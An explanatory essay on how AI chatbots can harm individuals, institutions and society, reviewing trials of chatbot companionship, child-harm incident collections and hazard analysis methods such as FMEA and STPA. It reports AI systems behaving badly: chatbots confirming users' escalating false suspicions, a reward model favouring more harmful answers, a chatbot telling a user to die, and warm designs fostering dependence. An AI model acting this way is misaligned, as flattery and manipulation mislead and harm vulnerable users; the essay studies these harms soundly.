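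*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent ones. Suppose two models each answer 75% of questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each has a separate 50% chance on the rest. They will match on 75% of questions, though neither has influenced the other.

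Two models may fail on the same medical question because they share training data or just because the question is difficult. The cause matters a lot for deciding whether AI companies have made their models too alike. It matters less to an engineer who wants a backup, because the patient is equally unprotected either way.

### Is adoption too slow for this to matter?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object that a billion users is less reach than it sounds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Companies can release a model to everyone overnight, but people and organisations take far longer to change how they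 work.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways that tests miss. A tool for predicting sepsis from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

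They also point out that regulators already slow risky uses, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices, and can add restraints. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced restraints such as circuit breakers.

Distinguishing availability from use improves estimates of reach, which should measure exposure instead of counting accounts. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week has little exposure to its faults.

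Use has grown a great deal since then. In September 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, 2.5 million businesses using its products, and more than 35 million weekly users of its work and coding tools (Sina, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). Two months earlier, it had counted just over two million businesses (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*). That is rapid growth for institutions thought to adopt slowly, but the count does not distinguish businesses that have rebuilt their operations around AI from those where a few employees use it to draft emails.

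Most use still seems to be light. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, just over 100 million ChatGPT users, or about one in 12, pay for it. About one in 34 use the work and coding tools. The total may also be inflated. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that OpenAI could be counting people with several accounts or devices more than once. But even if a quarter of the accounts were duplicates, 900 million people would remain, and the expected harm would fall by only a quarter.

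Narayanan and Kapoor themselves limit how far the argument goes. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they explain that they expect gradual effects on jobs because adoption is slow. Their separate argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from 2025, they also acknowledge that AI companions and the harms of sycophancy (a chatbot's excessive agreement with its users) surprised most observers.

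AI companions spread quickly because people could use them without an institution's permission. A hospital that wants a model to assess patients may have to satisfy its lawyers, its doctors and a regulator, and any of them can delay it for years. But a patient can describe their symptoms to the same model at home without waiting for that approval. Slow adoption by institutions therefore protects people from mistakes that hospitals, courts and banks might make with AI, but does much less for someone who turns to a chatbot alone during a crisis.

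## How does harm arise when AI is part of social life?

A person who uses a chatbot every evening may get good answers for years and still end up worse off. They may have stopped calling friends, or the local clinic may have closed its advice line because fewer people were ringing it. Social embedding, meaning how far people and institutions have reorganised around a system, captures this harm in a way that reach, the number of users, does not. A chatbot could have a billion users who would hardly notice if it vanished, and a thousand others who have reorganised their lives around it.

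An embedded system can therefore do harm while it works as designed. Suppose a university gives its students an AI assistant for stress and loneliness, and every answer is kind and accurate. Harm could still arise in four ways:

- **Repeated personal interaction.** A student talks to the assistant for an hour every night and gradually sees less of other people.
- **Feedback between system and user.** The student gives agreeable answers high ratings. The developer trains the next version on those ratings, so it agrees more readily, and the student confides in it more.
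- **Institutions losing skills or alternatives.** Fewer students book counsellors, so the university does not replace the ones who leave. A student who needs a human counsellor then waits for months.
- **Shifts in shared information or opportunity.** The university starts to offer therapy only to students whom the assistant refers. Students who never use it lose their chance of treatment.

Checking the assistant's answers one at a time would reveal none of this. Researchers have documented some harms to individuals fairly well. The evidence of harm to average users is mixed, and the claim that AI damages institutions still rests mostly on inference.

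### What a month of conversation does

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which MIT and OpenAI researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose.

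After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so something other than ChatGPT, such as a holiday or the time of year, could explain both changes.

Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and chat more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the results may not apply to a teenager who talks for hours every night.

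The random assignment gives better evidence about the voices. Among people who spent the same amount of time, those who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. However, the voices also led people to talk for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), so adjusting for time removes part of the voices' effect.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that tested the chatbot's manner directly. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions joked, talked about themselves and showed interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

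Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people with warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and that sadness rose toward the end of the trial. Across all versions, 23% of participants grew to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional topics. The pattern comes from questionnaires and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

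Warmth made no measurable difference to emotional health. The gap between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any average effect over a month was probably tiny. People who discussed emotional topics finished slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once. This comparison suggested that the political conversations had helped rather than that the emotional ones had hurt, but they had not assigned people to it at random.

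A month may be too short for harm to appear. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two standardised associations gives the size of this route:

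engagement → less time with people → well-being: −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A user whose engagement is one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. The chatbot may not cause even that difference, because the second survey measured all three variables at the same time. Unhappiness could have come first and led people to withdraw and chat more.

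Some trials find benefits. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which one session with a purpose-built chatbot reduced people's distress. The comparison group only filled in questionnaires, so talking to almost anyone might have helped too. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers randomly gave some students a well-being app for six weeks, and it helped them maintain positive feelings such as calm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube. In another experiment it reviews, daily texting with a human peer helped more than texting with a chatbot.

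The AI systems' different purposes may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Unlike a companion, a tool for getting over a breakup has a goal and an endpoint. But the studies also differed in their participants and comparison groups, so nobody can yet tell how much each difference contributed.

### A figure from simulated patients

Fearnley and Habli cite a much more alarming study, which they say found mental deterioration in over 34.4% of "participants" who regularly talked to character-based chatbots. That study, *EmoAgent* by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), used simulated patients instead of human participants. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play patients with depression, delusions or psychosis. The simulated patients talked to four Character.AI characters and answered a psychiatric questionnaire before and after each conversation.

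The 34.4% is the average rate at which depression scores worsened in one of two chat styles. Three simulated patients each had eight conversations with each of four characters, and scores worsened in 33 of the 96 conversations. Any rise counted, even one point on a 27-point scale. Clinicians consider a rise of five points meaningful. In the same chat style, such a rise happened in at most 8.3% of conversations with any of the three characters for which Qiu and colleagues list a rate. In the other style, it happened in 29.2% of conversations with a domineering chief executive character.

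Delusion scores worsened in more than 90% of conversations. A rate this high may reflect how GPT-4o plays a deluded patient after ten rounds of role-play. The characters also included a demon and a sadistic villain, which are popular on the site but not typical companions. Simulations like this can find replies that might hurt someone, such as encouragement to avoid other people, but they cannot show how many people such replies have hurt.

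### Harm that averages hide

A few people can suffer severe harm when the average effect is near zero, and even Kirk and colleagues' trial was too small to detect rare harms. Incident reports are better at finding such cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have. The largest group, 475 incidents, involved harm to a child's dignity or identity, and another 409 involved psychological harm. About a third of all incidents involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation.

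In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nude images, which they then passed around. The app worked as its makers intended, and the girls had never used it. In another case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a Character.AI character. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a safety rule. We cannot tell from news reports whether the boy would have lived without the chatbot, but the images clearly harmed the girls in Almendralejo.

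Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 incidents (59%) mainly to how people had deployed, designed or overseen a product, and 196 (15%) to faulty model behaviour. That fits the idea that systems can do harm without malfunctioning. The split is tentative, though, because the two researchers who classified the incidents agreed only moderately about what had gone wrong.

The counts are also weak evidence of how common each harm is, because journalists report scandals at schools but rarely report that a child has slowly become dependent on a chatbot. The collection also doesn't include the number of children who used the same products without harm.

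### Feedback between system and user

Slower processes can show up in conversation logs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. To protect privacy, Claude models rated the conversations.

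About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

There is less evidence of actual harm than of potential harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some of them ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not reflect their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it.

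Sharma and colleagues consider these rates lower bounds, since people who regret something may never return to say so. But the rating model's errors could also push the rates up. If it flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

The logs are more useful for showing how the feedback works. Most of the conversations that could distort beliefs escalated. A user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user came back with a bigger one. Some users built elaborate stories of surveillance this way. Requests for moral verdicts or ready-made messages usually did not escalate, but those users kept returning for the next instruction.

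Training can extend the feedback beyond one conversation. Users gave a thumbs-up to the potentially harmful conversations more often than to conversations in general, so a developer that trains on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential for harm. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that developers who collect ratings after one session will overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

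Using AI also makes people more likely to choose it again. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. Support for the AI grew even among people who had first asked for a human.

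People answered that question immediately afterwards, so the effect might have faded by the next day. However, Shi and colleagues reanalysed the 28-day ChatGPT trial and found that daily conversations about personal topics shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans. Contact with people can have the opposite effect. In the five-minute experiments, people who had wanted an AI but got a human became more willing to choose a human.

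### When harm becomes systemic

Systemic harm damages something people share, such as a court, a labour market or trust in the news. Fearnley and Habli draw on the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who wrote in 2023 that systemic injustice occurs when a complex system maintains an unjust structure. In her account, the system reinforces itself, adapts, and shapes people's identities to fit it.

Suppose most employers in a city use the same model to screen applicants, and it undervalues people who took time off to raise children. Those people get fewer jobs and less experience, so next year their low scores look justified. If a regulator bans the model from using career breaks, the next version infers them from employment dates. Eventually some parents decide they are not suited to senior jobs and stop applying. Without those applicants, employers can no longer find evidence that the model is wrong.

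Fearnley and Habli treat systemic injustice and systemic harm as the same thing, but systemic harm can occur without systemic injustice. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, damaged hospitals and airlines without maintaining any unjust structure. Haslanger's account explains why some harms are so persistent, but it does not cover every harm to an institution.

Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, offer a broader classification with five types of harm:

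| Type of harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system demeans or stereotypes a social group | An image generator draws nearly every nurse as a woman |
| Allocative | People lose opportunities or resources | A healthcare model underestimates the needs of Black patients |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | A voice assistant misunderstands a regional accent |
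| Interpersonal | A system damages relationships, privacy, well-being or control over one's life | Students circulate fake nude images of a girl at their school |
| Social system | A system damages knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Fake news stories weaken trust in an election |

Only social system harms are systemic by definition, but the other types can become systemic as they accumulate. A bank that wrongly refuses one loan harms one person, but if it wrongly refuses thousands in the same district, shops close and people who never applied for a loan lose their jobs.

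### Institutions that lose skills or alternatives

Reliable technology can make an institution fragile. Suppose ten caseworkers in a benefits office decide 200 claims a week. An AI system starts deciding 95% of the claims and does it well, so the office keeps one caseworker for the rest. If the system then fails for a week, that caseworker can decide 20 claims at the old pace, and 180 people wait for money they may need for food. If the system had failed in its first month, when all ten caseworkers were still there, nobody would have had to wait longer.

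The office has also lost people who could notice mistakes. Ten caseworkers who see every claim might realise that the system is refusing too many disabled applicants, but a single caseworker who sees only the 5% it passes on probably would not.

Institutions often lose skills without harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. A similar test would suit institutions. The benefits office can safely lose the ability to file paper forms, but it still needs to be able to recognize a wrong decision.

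There is little direct evidence that AI is already weakening institutions in this way, though one incident in Jiao and colleagues' collection comes fairly close. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore misidentified a student's bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The error was ordinary, but nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. The incident shows that the institution trusted the system too much, but not that its staff had lost the ability to identify such objects themselves.

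Arguments about whole societies go further beyond the evidence. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI could gradually displace people from important roles in the economy and culture, and that people would then lose the ability to keep both in line with human values. Sharma and colleagues add an intermediate step, in which teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

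That is plausible, but an institution's heavy use of AI would not be enough to show that it is happening. A better test would be to switch the system off for a day without warning and compare staff who had used it for a year with similar staff, chosen at random, who had not.

### Shifts in shared information and opportunity

AI can also harm people who never use it by changing what those around them believe or can offer. A job applicant who never uses AI could get no interviews if all employers rely on similar models, as in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation.

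The best experimental evidence about shared beliefs comes from Kirk and colleagues' trial. After a month with a warm version of the model, people scored about 5 points higher on a measure of belief that AI is conscious and has feelings than people with a cold version. A single conversation had no such effect. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

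Companies may make chatbots warmer simply because customers like it. If the effect in the trial holds for the public, this choice could also influence a future political debate about whether AI systems deserve rights. However, a shift in survey answers is far from a change in the law.

Evidence about democracy is weaker. Fearnley and Habli's example of propaganda illustrates a kind of harm without measuring it. Sharma and colleagues mention that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches. If many of them use the same model, their speeches may start to sound alike, but that alone would not show that anyone had changed their position.

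Jiao and colleagues report that harm to individual children is often linked to harm to the wider population. This link results partly from their method, because they aimed to give every incident one code for harm to individuals and another for harm to society. For instance, they also count the death of the 14-year-old boy as damage to public health. The wider harm is easier to see in Almendralejo, where the images spread through a whole school.

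### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that waiting for better evidence makes a technology harder to change. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could easily have limited cars in 1910, but few people then could have predicted suburbs where people would need a car to buy food.

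This dilemma applies even to software that developers can update quickly, because replacing a chatbot does not undo what users have changed in their own lives. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and people were more likely to do so after a month than after a single conversation. Someone who has lost touch with friends over several years may find it much harder to lose an AI companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the consequences of interrupting such a relationship may depend on how and why it is interrupted. A developer withdrawing a harmful companion therefore has to consider how the withdrawal could hurt users.

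The dilemma is only a tendency. Researchers can run trials while a product is still new, and a month was enough to show that how much people want a chatbot can diverge from how much they like it. Participants also found the colder versions more appealing over time, so a developer that made its chatbot less relationship-seeking might lose little of its appeal in the long run. However, no one in the trial switched from a warm version to a cold one, as existing users would have to do if a developer made that change.

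Institutions can protect themselves by keeping alternatives to the AI system. The benefits office could employ three caseworkers instead of one and have them decide some claims by hand every week. It would have to pay the extra caseworkers even in years when the system works well and they look like a waste of money.

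## Can hazard analysis find harms to society?

The benefits office can keep three caseworkers instead of one only if somebody foresees what might happen with only one. Hazard analysis could reveal such dangers, but engineers developed most versions for machines that break or explode. Some versions start from a failing part, some from an unwanted event, and some from a loss that people want to avoid. The last kind can find some harms to society, but somebody has to name the harm first, and it helps most when somebody has the power to prevent the harm.

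### Starting from a part that fails

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would happen if it did. They have used it on the space shuttle and in US nuclear plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, divide it into seven steps:

1. List everything the part has to do.
2. For each function, list the ways it could go wrong (the "failure modes").
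3. Work out the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur.
5. List the checks that could detect the failure, and score how likely it is to slip past them.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
7. Decide what to do about each failure, starting with the highest numbers.

(Rismani and colleagues run the scale in step five the other way, but then a failure that is easy to detect would get a higher risk number.)

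Suppose a chatbot has a filter that should catch messages about suicide. Missing one could lead to a death, so the engineers score the failure's severity at 10. If they score its likelihood at 3 and the difficulty of detecting it at 7, its risk priority number is 10 × 3 × 7 = 210. A synthetic voice that stutters might score 2 × 9 × 2 = 36, so they work on the filter first. The multiplication can also mislead them, because a failure that could kill someone can get the same number as one that couldn't. For example, a filter failure scored at 10 × 2 × 5 and a lost chat history scored at 4 × 5 × 5 both come to 100.

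In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA does not suit AI. The method assumes that parts fail at random and at measurable rates, but software does not fail this way. With machine learning, people also design only how the model learns, not what it learns. This objection seems stronger against FMEA's scores than against its list of possible failures, because an engineer who cannot estimate how often the filter will miss a message can still write down that it might.

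The bigger problem with using FMEA to find social harm is that it starts from what a part is supposed to do. If a companion chatbot's function is to keep people talking, an engineer will list "the user gets bored" as a failure. The engineer won't list a lonely teenager talking to it until two in the morning, because the chatbot is working as intended. Khlaaf argues more generally that safety engineers must also consider harm from what the designers intended.

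Engineers can apply FMEA to a process as well as to a part. They could include "a parent notices that the child is withdrawing" as a step and ask how it might fail. But they would have to think of the parent themselves, because a list of the chatbot's parts wouldn't include one.

### Starting from an event

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle. The engineer writes its possible causes on the left, with barriers that could stop each cause from leading to the event, and its consequences on the right, with barriers that could reduce the harm. Fuller versions also show conditions that could weaken a barrier.

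Fearnley and colleagues drew one for toxic replies from a chatbot. One path through it looks like this:

too little monitoring → (adversarial testing) → toxic reply → (limits on use) → psychological harm

The barriers are in brackets. In adversarial testing, testers try to provoke bad replies before users see any. Toxic replies suit the method because each one is a distinct event. In 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a user to die after the user asked a true-or-false question about American households led by grandparents.

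Drawing the path also makes a weak barrier easier to spot. A limit on use might prevent a second toxic reply, but it does little for someone who has already read the first. The engineer might add another barrier on the right side of the diagram, such as a quick way to reach a person.

### Starting from a loss

STPA, the method Leveson developed, begins with losses instead of parts or events. A loss can involve anything that the people affected consider unacceptable to lose, so the method isn't restricted to injuries. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on checking whether AI meets ethical requirements, gives fairness and reputation as examples of what can be lost.

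After listing the losses, the analysts identify hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. They also decide where the system ends, then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what can constrain whom. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. Downward arrows show its actions, and upward arrows show the feedback it receives.

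For each action, the analysts ask when it could be unsafe to:

- leave it out;
- take it at all;
- take it too early or too late;
- continue it for too long or stop it too soon.

The last step is to work out why a controller might act unsafely and turn the answer into a requirement. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things every controller needs: a goal that includes safety, the power to act, feedback about what is happening, and a working model of what it controls. An unsafe action often means that one of these is missing or wrong. For human controllers, analysts commonly look for missing or late feedback, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and errors in written procedures (*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, 2026).

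### A companion chatbot for teenagers

Suppose a company offers AI characters that act as friends to users aged 13 to 17. Researchers disagree about how often such chatbots hurt people, but a plausible harm is enough to begin a hazard analysis. The analysts might agree on five losses:

- **L1:** A teenager dies or is injured.
- **L2:** A teenager becomes mentally ill, or an existing illness gets worse.
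- **L3:** A teenager loses friends or the confidence to make them.
- **L4:** Private conversations reach someone who uses them against the teenager.
- **L5:** A town loses human services for teenagers, such as school counsellors.

L1 would be on any traditional list of harms, but L5, a systemic harm, would not. The analysts then identify three hazards:

- **H1:** The chatbot stays in character while a user is in danger of suicide (L1, L2).
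- **H2:** A teenager relies on the chatbot instead of people, and nobody who could help knows (L2, L3).
- **H3:** Schools plan their services as if the chatbot could replace counsellors (L2, L5).

The control structure has four main controllers. A regulator sets rules for the company. The company trains the model, updates it and decides who may use it. The model steers the conversation. Parents can limit their child's phone use or talk to their child.

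One unsafe control action is that *the model continues a role-play for too long after the user has shown signs of planning suicide* (H1). This could happen if the user describes the plan as part of the story, or hints at it over several evenings while the filter checks one message at a time. In both cases, the filter might work as its designers specified.

Another is that *the company releases a warmer character to teenagers when it has measured only how much users like their first session* (H2). The company assumes that people who enjoy the chatbot are better off. That assumption may be wrong, because the early appeal of warm versions faded in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

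| Controller | Feedback it lacks | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether a story is only a story, and what the user said on earlier evenings | Check the past 30 days of conversation for signs of suicidal intent. If they appear, leave the character in the next reply and offer human help |
| Company | How users' mood, sleep and time with friends change over months | Test a warmer character for three months before a general release, and agree beforehand which results would stop it |
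| Parents | How long and how late their child talks to the characters | Show parents the hours of use. Alert an adult whom the teenager has chosen if there are signs of suicidal intent |
| Regulator | How many teenagers are in difficulty across all companies, and where schools are cutting counselling | Collect hours of use and crisis counts from every company in one format, and compare them with schools' staffing |

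The numbers are only illustrative, but engineers or auditors could test whether a company had met each requirement. The requirements can conflict. An alert might save a life (L1), but it reveals something private (L4) and could put a teenager with a violent parent in more danger, so the teenager chooses the adult. Some users may still move to a chatbot that sends no alerts. The analysts can see that L1 and L4 conflict because both losses are on the list, but they can't use STPA to decide which matters more.

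An FMEA of the same product would probably identify failures such as a filter missing a plainly worded message or a server crashing during a crisis. It would probably miss the release of the warmer character, because no part fails, and the loss of school counsellors, because counsellors are not part of the product.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes a similar gap in a real project, a Dutch early-warning system for sepsis in premature babies. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, but a doctor who trusts the model too much or misreads its alarm could still make the wrong diagnosis.

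### Institutions as causes and as victims

Supporters of system safety argue that it transfers well to AI because its practitioners never studied machines in isolation. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, quotes Leveson's description of the field, which includes political processes, managers' attitudes, the legal system and public sentiment. In the 2022 chapter, Dobbe draws seven lessons for AI from her work:

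1. Reliable parts do not make a system safe.
2. Accidents involve the whole organisation around a machine, so a simple chain of events explains them poorly.
3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk.
4. Operators' errors come from the conditions they work in.
5. Reliable software can be dangerous, because most serious software accidents come from flawed requirements instead of coding errors.
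6. Systems drift towards higher risk, and people can watch for the signs.
7. Blame makes it harder to learn what happened.

Predictive policing illustrates the first lesson. Developers can remove bias from a model's predictions, but if officers already over-police a neighbourhood, they will still make more arrests there. Those arrests can then become training data for the next model.

Dobbe's most relevant case for social harm is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Some families had to sell their homes, and there were suicides. The officials had used a system that classified people by risk. In Dobbe's analysis, the system relied on illegitimate data, ignored how an accusation affects a family, and had no safeguards against error. Dobbe thinks analysts would "naturally" have identified the hazards if they had included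 the effects on people. That may be right, but Dobbe was analyzing a known disaster, and hazards are much easier to identify afterwards.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2020) look for the causes of AI failures outside the model. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how drivers behaved but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe write that US accident investigators named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. Dobbe's chapter describes the finding more carefully, saying that the investigators treated the driver's role as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors.

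In another of Raji and Dobbe's cases, a cancer centre in Houston invested $62 million in an IBM system that recommended treatments. Privacy laws kept the system from learning from patients' records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles, and doctors never trusted it enough to use it on patients.

These cases are good evidence that institutions help to cause AI failures, but weaker evidence that the methods can find harm *to* institutions. The woman in Arizona died of physical injuries, a loss any safety engineer would have listed. The older tradition covered organisations and politics mainly as causes of accidents, so looking for harm to them extends that tradition. STPA makes this easy because analysts only have to add such harms to the list of losses.

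Kroll and colleagues also warn that organizations can disregard the feedback they receive. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. Staff responded by changing the risk model's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram and teenage girls' mental health. The companion chatbot's developer could run the three-month trial and then explain away the results.

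Engineers who keep large websites running use one partial remedy. They agree with managers in advance how much failure the company will tolerate, and new features wait if the site exceeds that limit. Managers can still override the limit, but Kroll and colleagues explain that doing so has a deliberate downside for them. The requirement to decide beforehand which trial results would stop a release works the same way.

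### What happened when researchers tried these methods on AI

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people from six companies (11 researchers, 9 advisers, 8 managers and 2 engineers) whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewers explained FMEA and STPA and asked how each might help. They concluded that the methods could give useful structure to disjointed and inconsistent work, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

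The participants gave first impressions, mostly from an hour's conversation, and did not try the methods on a product during the study. An earlier, more pessimistic study by Martelaro and colleagues, with eight participants, concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning, partly because teams had little incentive to use them.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon then carried out STPA on three systems:

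| System | Where the information came from | Examples of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning for premature babies, using linear regression | A meeting with the developers and a published paper | Death or injury, privacy, the doctor's reputation |
| Insulin dosing that learns by trial and error | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months | Death or injury, comfort and autonomy, money |
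| Image generators for planning films | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | Creativity, diversity, accessibility |

They found that the four steps worked but needed changes, which they published as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Under PHASE, analysts include social losses from the start. They draw boundaries around the work of developing and using a model, because developers have more control over that work than over what the model learns. They also account for changes in roles. For example, the sepsis model advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to act on its alarms, the model in effect controls them. PHASE also adds loss scenarios in which an update or a new use makes earlier safeguards inadequate.

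The analysis of the image generators found 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the training data, 16 in building the model into a product and 9 in a film-maker's use of it. Many involved two teams. For example, the ethics staff might send their image-filtering requirements too late, and the product team would then use old settings. Testing the finished model could reveal a bad filter, but not that the requirements had arrived late.

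The counts are weak evidence of how well the method works. The 22 unsafe actions came from examining only four control actions, so an analyst who included more control actions would probably have found more. One person carried out each analysis, then checked it against published research and with experts. This shows that an analyst can use STPA to produce a long and sensible list, but not how many of the hazards are real or how many the analyst missed. For a stronger test, researchers could take the original plans for a product whose harms are now known, remove its name, give the plans to separate teams using different methods, and count the harms each method finds.

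The lists of losses can also be incomplete. For the image generators, one hazard was that a video spreads false and harmful information. Rismani and colleagues linked it to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation, but their list has no loss for a public that believes something false. The losses came from values that artists, engineers and ethics staff mentioned, and viewers were not among those groups. PHASE can handle systemic harm, and its worked example on COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts, includes "loss of justice". But even researchers who set out to include social harm can miss harms to people they don't consult.

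### Choosing a context first

Khlaaf proposes that assessors define where and how people will use an AI system before they look for hazards. The idea comes from automated driving, where an "operational design domain" describes the conditions in which a car should work properly. Khlaaf's version for AI has five categories: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise (such as training data or an interface), characteristics the law may protect (such as age or race), and assets such as data and money. Assessors then ask what could go wrong in each combination.

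A developer whose model has many uses would need a separate assessment for each one. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular design rather than vehicles in general. The model behind the companion chatbot might also power a homework tutor. Assessors would worry about wrong answers and cheating with the tutor but dependence with the companion, so a single assessment of the model would probably not cover either use properly.

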